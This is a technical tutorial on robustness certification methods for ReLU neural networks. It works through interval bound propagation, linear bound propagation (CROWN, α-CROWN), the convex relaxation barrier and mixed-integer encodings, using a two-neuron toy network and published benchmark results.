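# Choosing a robustness certification method by network size: interval bounds, mixed-integer solvers, multi-neuron relaxations and branch-and-bound

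## What does certification decide, and what makes a network large?

Robustness certification means proving that no small change to a given input can alter a neural network's answer. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and that the network then misclassifies. Testing can find such inputs, but showing that a stated region contains none requires a certificate, which covers every input in that region.

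Several families of algorithms produce certificates. Interval bound propagation pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly and uses a general-purpose optimisation solver on that description. Multi-neuron relaxations replace the network's behaviour with a larger, simpler set of possible behaviours, and branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases until each one is easy. These methods differ enormously in how much computation they need and how much they can prove, and the usual advice is to choose among them by the size of the network. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, recommends exact methods for small models and much looser ones for large models. Following that advice requires knowing what the methods decide and what "size" means, and the literature is much clearer about what they decide.

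### The margin problem

Each layer of a feed-forward ReLU network takes the vector z from the layer before it and computes h = Wz + b, where the weights W and biases b are fixed. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(h, 0), to every entry, replacing negative values with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

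The perturbation region around an input x₀ contains every x whose entries each differ from those of x₀ by at most a radius ε, written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. For an image, this region is a box with one dimension for every pixel value. When pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Work on small colour photographs typically uses 2/255 or 8/255, and work on handwritten digits uses up to 0.3. Li and colleagues note that a radius of 0.5 would be pointless because an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

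Certification now becomes an optimisation problem. Let y₀ be the true class and y′ a rival. The margin is

M(y₀, y′) = the minimum, over all x in the region, of f(x)₍y₀₎ − f(x)₍y′₎,

where f(x)₍y₎ is the score of class y. If M is positive for every rival, the true class wins everywhere in the region and the network is certifiably robust at x₀. With ten classes there are nine such problems per image; with two hundred there are 199. A verifier need not find M exactly. Any lower bound on M will do so long as it is above zero, and the cheap methods live off this fact.

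Other safety properties have much the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. One property requires that the network's score for "clear of conflict" never exceed 1,500 when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. This property compares the score with a fixed threshold instead of a rival class's score.

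### A network small enough to solve by hand

A toy network of this threshold kind makes the methods easy to compare. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each free to vary between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, which gives four cases, and y is linear in each.

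| Sign of a | Sign of b | y equals | Largest value in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 | b ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| a ≥ 0 | b ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| a ≤ 0 | b ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| a ≤ 0 | b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1, and the property holds with 0.5 to spare. This becomes a margin problem if the true class has a constant score of 2.5 and the rival class has the score y. The region is centred at (0, 0) with radius 1, and the exact margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

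### Proofs, attacks and what lies between them

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Suppose one method shows that y is at most 2.4 on the toy network and another shows that it is at most 2.7. Both methods may be sound, but only the first proves the property. The second has to return "unknown". When an incomplete method fails in this way, its user can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the bound is just too loose.

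An attack searches the region for an input that breaks the property, usually by following the network's gradients. If the toy region grows from [−1, 1] to [−r, r] in each input, the largest y grows to 2r, so the property holds for every r up to 1.25, which is the exact robust radius. An attack at r = 1.4 might find the point (1.4, 0), where y is 2.8, and this would show that the robust radius is below 1.4. A verifier that succeeds at r = 1 shows that the radius is at least 1. A failed attack guarantees nothing, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out, because a counterexample may exist where the search did not look.

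An attack and a verifier can also bound a network's robust accuracy over a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack breaks 200 of those, and a verifier certifies 600, the network's true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. The other 150 correctly classified images are undecided. A better verifier can reduce that number without any change to the network, so certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier.

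### Unstable neurons

The hand calculation needed four cases because a and b can each take either sign in the region. Such neurons are called unstable. A neuron is stable if its input provably keeps one sign throughout the region. A stable ReLU is linear over the region because it either passes its input through unchanged or always outputs zero.

Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the input region as well as the network. If x₁ ranges only from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ only from −0.25 to 0.25, then a and b both stay between 0.25 and 1.25. Neither neuron can switch off, so the network reduces to y = 2x₁ and no cases remain. The number of unstable neurons also depends on the verifier, which must bound a neuron's input before it can call the neuron stable. A loose bound may straddle zero even when the true range does not.

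With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ cases. Each case is a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints), which computers solve efficiently, but there can be too many cases to solve them all. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of these networks, because their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

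### Why exact answers cost so much

A cleverer algorithm almost certainly could not avoid the cases in general. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe that none exists.

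The proof builds a network from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or". One ReLU is enough to compute a clause, since 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 if any of the three conditions is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up its n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Other ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

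*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original argument. The repaired proof works by guessing the state of every ReLU and solving the resulting linear program, rather than guessing a violating input, which might in principle take too many digits to write down. A network with a bounded number of ReLUs can therefore be checked in polynomial time, however many linear operations surround them. The difficulty comes from the unstable ReLUs, since stable ones do not switch between states.

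Strictly speaking, NP-completeness describes the attacker's problem. According to *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), finding an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ box is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, while proving that none exists is coNP-complete. A single adversarial example proves that a network is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but a proof of robustness may have no comparably short form. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving robustness is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer, one output and a threshold, which is exactly the form of the toy network.

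The second hardness result concerns approximate answers with a guarantee, such as a certified radius that is never less than a tenth of the true one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the robust radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and the o(1) term vanishes as n grows. Because ln n grows without limit, this also rules out any constant factor. The proof covers perturbations measured by the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 norm), not by the largest single change, though the result is usually stated more broadly. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, later showed that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative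 factor is NP-hard.

These results all concern the worst case and don't predict how hard trained networks are to verify. On small networks where the exact radius was known, the fast bounds of Weng and colleagues came within a factor of two to three of it in less than a ten-thousandth of the time. The worst-case hardness does not, however, depend on weights being set to exact values. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that even after small Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every starting network, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. But the starting networks in that proof again encode logic puzzles, and the theorem doesn't cover typical trained networks. Only experiments can show how well each method works on those.

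### Six measures of size

Researchers report network size in at least six ways: the number of neurons, the number of parameters (weights and biases), the depth, the number of inputs, the number of unstable neurons, and the training dataset.

A network or layer can have far more parameters than neurons, or far fewer. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The first layer of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has more than three million neurons but only 1,792 parameters, because it is convolutional, meaning it slides the same small filters across the whole picture. Parameter counts are therefore much more useful for estimating memory than for estimating the number of cases.

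Depth and input dimension also matter because a ReLU network divides its input space into regions, on each of which it is linear, and an exact method can visit every region. Froese and colleagues show that this takes time roughly n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, for n neurons, ℓ layers and d inputs, and that under another standard assumption no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case. With few inputs, this is far less than 2ⁿ. One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, but with only two inputs, the neurons correspond to 1,000 lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 500,501 pieces.

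The measures of network size can give very different results on the benchmarks of the field's annual competition. The figures below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
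| CIFAR-100 ResNets | image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Conditional GAN | image generation | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 | image classification | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values |

The conditional GAN has up to a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformer, but far fewer inputs that can vary. It generates a picture of the road ahead from five numbers, a requested distance to the next vehicle and four noise values, and a second network, joined to the first, estimates the distance from the picture. The vision transformer, a classifier that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, takes 3,072 pixel values, all of which can vary. Dividing each free input into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes for the GAN and 10³⁰⁷² for the vision transformer. VGG-16 has no fixed rank by number of free inputs, since some of its properties let a single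 pixel vary and others the whole image.

Many papers indicate a network's size only by naming its dataset. The usual datasets, from smallest input to largest, are MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 inputs), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072), Tiny ImageNet (12,288) and ImageNet (about 150,000 after the usual resizing). Li and colleagues rate each method's scalability by the largest of these on which anyone has used it to certify a network at a radius of at least 1/255. The dataset works as a shorthand for network size, but it determines only the number of inputs.

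The words "small" and "large" are no firmer. In 2018 Weng and colleagues called networks of more than 10,000 neurons large. For Li and colleagues a network of that size is large by the standards of MNIST and small by those of CIFAR-10, where about 100,000 neurons counts as moderate. There are no agreed boundaries, so any set of bands is a convention. The one adopted here goes by ReLU neurons:

| Band | ReLU neurons | Example |
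|---|---|---|
| Small | up to about 1,000 | ACAS Xu, with 300 |
| Medium | about 1,000 to 100,000 | the 10,000-neuron digit and photograph classifiers of Weng and colleagues |
| Large | more than 100,000 | VGG-16 |

The number of unstable neurons would predict difficulty better than the total number of neurons, but it changes with the input, the radius and the verifier. The size bands therefore use the total, which anyone can read from the architecture before running anything. As a result, a medium network at a tiny radius may behave like a small one. Transformers fit the bands poorly because much of their difficulty comes from operations other than ReLU.

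## How do interval and linear bounds work, and why do they lose precision?

The fastest verifiers compute limits for each neuron that hold whether the network's unstable neurons are on or off, instead of checking each combination separately. They then check whether the limits on the output are enough to prove the property. This works on networks far too large for exact methods, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything. Their looseness depends mostly on how much information the method carries from one layer to the next.

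### Two numbers per neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. For the input pixels these are x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε. An affine layer, which computes Wz + b, gives its largest output when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight sits at its lower limit. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

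l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU is non-decreasing, so applying it to these limits gives the output limits max(l′, 0) and max(u′, 0), which the next layer uses as its input limits.

This form of the rule needs four matrix multiplications per layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues halve that number in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) by storing each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. The affine layer becomes μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A normal forward pass takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

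On the toy network, where x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, IBP finds that a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, both lie between 0 and 2, so IBP bounds their sum y by 4. The true maximum is 2, which is below the threshold of 2.5, but IBP's bound is above it, so IBP returns "unknown". The sum could reach 4 only if a and b were both 2, but a = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and b = 2 requires x₂ = −1. IBP can't rule out this impossible combination because the intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same inputs.

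The same thing happens when a verifier bounds two class scores separately and subtracts them. If a hidden neuron h, between 0 and 2, adds 3h to the true class's score and 2h to the rival's, separate intervals allow a true score of 0 alongside a rival score of 4, for a margin of −4. Subtracting the weights first gives a margin of h, which is never negative. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last layer with the property before they compute any bound. This takes no extra computation, but it works only at the output, where there is no ReLU between the weights and the subtraction. It doesn't help the toy network, which has a single output.

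### How the error grows with depth

IBP loses the relationships between neurons, and the resulting error grows quickly with depth, even without ReLUs. For example, a layer that turns (p, q) into (p + q, p − q) gives (2p, 2q) when applied twice. If p and q start between −1 and 1, the outputs after ten such layers lie between −32 and 32. IBP doubles the half-width at every layer, so its interval after ten layers runs from −1,024 to 1,024, which is 32 times too wide.

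Real networks have less regular weights, but IBP loses precision on them for the same reason. It multiplies half-widths by the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative influences of the same input never cancel. Training can greatly reduce this problem. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have good IBP bounds, and those bounds were close to what a solver that needs far more computation could prove. For networks trained without verification in mind, IBP is usually much too loose.

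### The triangle

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the relationships between neurons by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of constants. Only unstable ReLUs need an approximation, because affine layers and stable ReLUs are linear, and composing linear functions gives another linear function.

Over an input range from l < 0 to u > 0, the graph of a ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is a triangle. If z is the neuron's input and v its output, the triangle consists of all points with

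v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. It is exact at both ends and worst at z = 0, where it lies above the true value by u|l|/(u − l). A wider range can have a smaller worst error. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare a neuron whose input runs from −2 to 18 with one whose input runs from −4 to 4. The formula gives a worst error of 1.8 for the first and 2 for the second. For a given width, the worst error is largest when the range is centered on zero, as it is for both neurons of the toy network.

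Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the verification problem into a linear program, which a standard solver can handle, but slowly for a large network. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, needs no solver. It keeps the triangle's upper edge but replaces the two lower edges with a single line, v ≥ αz. Any slope α between 0 and 1 is sound because such a line never rises above the ReLU. CROWN sets α to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, uses the same idea and also accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

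The fast bounds of Weng and colleagues kept the lower line parallel to the upper one. Letting its slope vary increased the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 21% on a four-layer digit classifier and by 26% on a seven-layer photograph classifier. On most of the networks tested, this took at most about twice as long to compute.

### Working backwards from the output

CROWN bounds the output by substitution, using one upper and one lower line per ReLU. It first writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line, which gives a linear function of the previous layer. It repeats this step layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function c·x + d, whose largest value over the perturbation region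 is c·x₀ + ε‖c‖₁ + d, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in c.

On the toy network, both upper lines have slope ½ and height 1 at zero, so

y ≤ (½a + 1) + (½b + 1) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do under IBP, so the bound improves from 4 to 3. This is still above 2.5, so the property remains unproved.

CROWN needs limits l and u on a neuron's input before it can draw the neuron's lines. It computes these limits layer by layer, starting with the earliest, by treating each neuron as an output and running the same backward substitution from there. A loose limit makes the triangle larger and may make a stable neuron look unstable. These errors then feed into the limits of every later layer.

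Verifiers can skip some of these backward passes. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that first runs IBP, then starts a backward pass from an intermediate layer only if that layer has unstable neurons. The tool also offers CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation because it takes all the intermediate bounds from IBP and runs a single backward pass from the output. On the toy network, CROWN-IBP gives the same bounds as CROWN because IBP's ranges for a and b are exact in the first layer, but in deeper networks its bounds are looser than CROWN's.

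### Optimising the slopes

CROWN sets each lower slope based on one neuron alone, and that choice can be poor for the network as a whole. In the toy network, u and |l| are both 2, so CROWN sets both slopes to 1 and obtains y ≥ a + b = 2x₁ ≥ −2. But y is a sum of ReLUs and can never be negative, and IBP finds the correct lower bound of 0. Linear bounds are therefore not always tighter than interval bounds, and a verifier that computes both can keep the better one.

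Setting both slopes to 0 would have given the right answer. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed in *Fast and Complete*, searches for such slopes automatically. The final bound is a function of the slopes, called α values, so the verifier can adjust them by gradient steps, resetting any that leave the range from 0 to 1. Every setting gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the same method as a recursion that finds limits for a layer's inputs, replaces its ReLUs with lines of adjustable slope, and passes the resulting linear function back to the previous layer.

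If the limits on the intermediate neurons stay fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the triangle linear program. α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than that program, because its slopes affect the intermediate limits as well as the output. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the linear program's bound was much tighter than CROWN's initial bound, but the optimised bound soon became tighter than both. Solving a new linear program with the improved limits then tightened the bound only slightly more. Xu and colleagues report that the optimisation is ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program, partly because it runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

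Optimisation leaves the upper bound for the toy property at 3. Both ReLUs have positive weights in y, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which have no adjustable slope.

### The convex barrier

A better solver would not help either. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both a and b equal 1. The triangle lets each ReLU output reach ½ · 1 + 1 = 1.5, so y can reach 3. The real network outputs 2 at this input, but y = 3 satisfies every constraint in the linear program, so no method that uses only the triangles can exclude it.

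In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that this limit applies to every verifier that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region around its graph, including IBP, CROWN and DeepPoly. The triangle is the smallest such region, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program built from triangles.

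The proof also covers dual methods, which assign a weight to each violation of the network's equations and adjust the weights to get the best bound. These methods can work on the original network, without the triangle relaxation, but Salman and colleagues showed that even the best weights give the same bound as the triangle linear program. The result also applies to other common activation functions, with the tightest convex region for each function in place of the triangle.

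α-CROWN's success against a linear program does not contradict this. The program it overtook used loose intermediate limits that someone had computed in advance. Salman and colleagues' barrier is the program with the tightest limits that the triangles allow, and finding those limits means solving further linear programs for the neurons in every earlier layer.

For each input in their experiments, they solved linear programs for the hidden neurons layer by layer, then one more for each rival class. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 10,000 programs per handwritten digit. At ten seconds each, this comes to roughly 28 hours of processor time for one image at one radius. The full study involved about 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

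Salman and colleagues first measured how many MNIST test images each method could certify. The network in the table below is small, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The linear bounds come from a fast algorithm by Wong and Kolter, in the same family as CROWN. The exact solver could run for up to an hour on each problem. The last column gives an upper bound on the share of images that are robust, based on the counterexamples the solver found.

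| Training | Radius | Fast linear bounds | Full triangle program | Exact solver | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For certification with linear bounds | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

On the adversarially trained network, the full triangle program certified about ten percentage points more than the fast bounds, and the exact solver added another 27. Most of the gap between the fast bounds and the exact solver therefore came from the triangle relaxation itself. This network had only 200 ReLUs, few enough for the exact solver to do much better even though it ran out of time on some images. On the network trained for certification, the three methods' results were within four points of one another.

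In a second experiment, on ten images of digits and ten photographs, Salman and colleagues compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. They did not compute exact radii. The certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's on digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller on photograph classifiers. The true robust radius lies between the two, so part of each gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. The exact solver's results on the small network suggest that much of the gap comes from loose certified bounds.

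The gap widened with depth, as expected if errors accumulate. For adversarially trained digit classifiers with 100 neurons per layer, the average attack radius was 1.9 times the certified radius with two hidden layers and 3.7 times with nine. Both figures come from the full triangle program, so errors built up even with the best limits for every neuron.

The barrier applies only to methods that treat a ReLU's output as a function of the single number z that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that produces z, and so takes account of the separate inputs to that sum. In the toy network, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can never exceed 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can never exceed 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the property.

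The toy network is a favorable case for this approach because its two inputs vary independently, unlike the neurons of a deep layer. But the approach also helped on larger networks from a public benchmark, where a fast algorithm based on these tighter regions certified more than the best method limited by the original barrier could. Verifiers can also get past the barrier by constraining several neurons jointly or by splitting unstable neurons into cases.

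### Time and memory

In a network with L layers of w neurons each, IBP multiplies a w × w matrix by a vector at every layer, so its running time grows as Lw². When CROWN bounds a whole layer, it carries w linear functions at once, and each step backwards multiplies two w × w matrices, which takes about w³ operations. A pass through all the layers takes Lw³, the figure Li and colleagues give for linear methods in their survey. Zhang and colleagues arrive at L²w³ because every layer needs its own backward pass, and *Certified but Private* (2026) counts CROWN's two nested loops the same way.

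The ratio of L²w³ to Lw² is Lw, the number of neurons in the network. By this count, CROWN does about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as IBP on a network of 10,000 neurons. In the toy network, with inputs ranging from −r to r, the extra work lowers the upper bound on y from 4r with IBP to 3r with the linear methods. An exact method gives 2r. The property is proved if the bound is at most 2.5.

| Method | Upper bound at r = 1 | Largest r proved | Growth of running time |
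|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | 0.625 | Lw² |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3 | 0.83 | L²w³ |
| α-CROWN | 3 | 0.83 | L²w³ for each optimisation step |
| Full triangle program | 3 | 0.83 | polynomial, with a linear program for each neuron's limits |
| Exact | 2 | 1.25 | exponential in the worst case |

Linear bounds are quick to compute on medium-sized networks. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 17 seconds per image on a single processor core for a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, and 49 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. The second network has about 10,000 neurons, and Salman and colleagues estimated that linear programs would take 28 hours for a network of that size. GPUs have widened this difference because they can do many matrix multiplications in parallel but are poorly suited to solving linear programs.

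A single backward pass takes little computation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier built around these bounds, compares the pass's running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation. Most of CROWN's computation comes from repeating the pass for the intermediate neurons. CROWN-IBP avoids this repetition, which makes it attractive for deep networks despite its looser bounds.

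On very wide networks, memory runs out first. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone occupy about 4 gigabytes. The verifier must also store the coefficients of its linear functions and the adjustable slopes, and all of this must normally fit on one GPU. The coefficients can take far more memory than the weights. With two consecutive layers of that width, a single coefficient matrix would occupy about 275 gigabytes if every neuron in the second layer needed its own linear bound.

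Long inputs can have the same effect as great depth. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) replaced words with synonyms to test language models that process a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so that each extra token adds another round of computation to bound. The running time of IBP and CROWN-IBP grew almost exactly in proportion to the length of the text. With a limit of 30 minutes per bound, full CROWN finished only 5 of 30 documents on one Mamba model, and all 5 had at most 64 tokens.

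## How does a mixed-integer solver certify a network, and when does it stop finishing?

Interval and linear bounds leave the toy property unproved because they don't treat the on and off cases of an unstable neuron separately. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does. The verifier encodes the network exactly, with one yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron, and runs a general-purpose solver on the encoding. If the solver finishes, its answer is exact up to numerical tolerance. It finishes in seconds on some networks with 100,000 ReLUs but runs for hours without an answer on others with 500.

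### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Take an unstable neuron with input z, output v, and limits l < 0 < u on its input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a variable s that may only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·s and v ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 0, the third inequality becomes v ≤ 0, which together with the first gives v = 0. The second then gives z ≤ 0, and the fourth holds because z is never below l. If s = 1, the fourth becomes v ≤ z, which together with the second gives v = z. The first then gives z ≥ 0, and the third holds because z never exceeds u. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. A stable neuron needs no binary variable.

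Optimisation specialists call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that switches off a constraint when it should not apply. Here the constants are −l and u. The encoding is still in use, and *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states the robustness problem in this form.

The rest of the network is already linear, so each affine layer becomes a set of equations. The perturbation region becomes two inequalities per pixel. The solver can then minimise the correct class's margin over a rival class, or search for any input that makes the margin negative. It can also treat the radius as a variable and find the exact robust radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

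### Solving the toy network

Let A and B be the outputs of the toy network's two ReLUs, so that y = A + B. Both neurons have limits −2 and 2, and with binary variables s and t the encoding is

A ≥ 0, A ≥ a, A ≤ 2s, A ≤ a + 2(1 − s),
B ≥ 0, B ≥ b, B ≤ 2t, B ≤ b + 2(1 − t).

The solver starts by letting s and t take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This relaxation is the triangle of the previous section. For a given z, v is largest where the last two inequalities of the general encoding meet, at s = (z − l)/(u − l). Its value there is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper edge. The first linear program therefore gives 3, as before. One solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with s = t = 0.75 and A = B = 1.5.

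A value of 0.75 isn't allowed, so the solver branches by fixing s at 0, then at 1, and solving a new linear program for each case.

| Program | Fixed variables | Largest y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 |
| 2 | s = 0 | 2 |
| 3 | s = 1 | 3 |
| 4 | s = 1, t = 0 | 2 |
| 5 | s = 1, t = 1 | 2 |

With s = 0, the first ReLU is off and y is at most ½b + 1, which never exceeds 2. This is below the threshold of 2.5, so the solver doesn't need to split that case on t. With s = 1, the bound is still 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where b is 0 but the relaxation allows B = 1. Splitting on t removes this error. The exact maximum is 2, so the property holds.

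On a real network the solver builds the same kind of tree, with one linear program at each node. It discards a branch once the bound there is good enough, and stops if it finds a real input that violates the property. It also adds cutting planes, linear inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. If time runs out, the best bound so far is still valid, so an unfinished run can still tighten a neuron's limits.

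### The price of loose limits

Any valid l and u make the encoding exact, but loose ones weaken the relaxation. Suppose l were −10 and u were 10 for both a and b. The true maximum would still be 2, but the first linear program would give 11. Fixing s would lower this to 6 in one case and 7 in the other, so the solver would have to split both cases again and solve seven programs instead of five. Seven is the size of the complete tree for two binary variables. For k variables, the complete tree has 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, and the solver avoids most of them only if the bounds from its linear programs let it discard branches early. Loose values of l and u also increase k, because they make stable neurons look unstable.

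Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into computing the limits. Their verifier first computes each neuron's limits with interval arithmetic, which is fast. It solves linear programs for tighter limits only if the neuron still looks unstable, because tighter limits on a stable neuron would not improve the encoding. It uses only interval arithmetic in the first layer, since the limits are exact there.

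They then removed one optimisation at a time on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1. The full verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. Going straight to linear programs raised the average to 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits once for all possible images, instead of for the small box around each one, raised it to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. The largest slowdown came from replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier MILP verifiers had done. The average rose to 4,598 seconds, almost all of it spent computing limits.

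### What the 2017 verifier could finish

On small digit classifiers, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the exact method that Katz and colleagues had used on ACAS Xu. Tjeng and colleagues also ran their verifier on the full test sets of much larger networks, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassifies, either unaltered or under some allowed perturbation. A range means that the solver ran out of time on some images. The perturbation radius is 0.1 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

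| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean time | Error under worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 200 | adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| Digits, one layer of 500 | for certification, semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| Digits, small convolutional | for certification, linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
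| Digits, small convolutional | adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Digits, larger convolutional | for certification, linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| Photographs, residual | for certification, linear bounds | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of the solver's running time. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long and had more than four times as many unstable neurons. The 500-neuron network took the longest.

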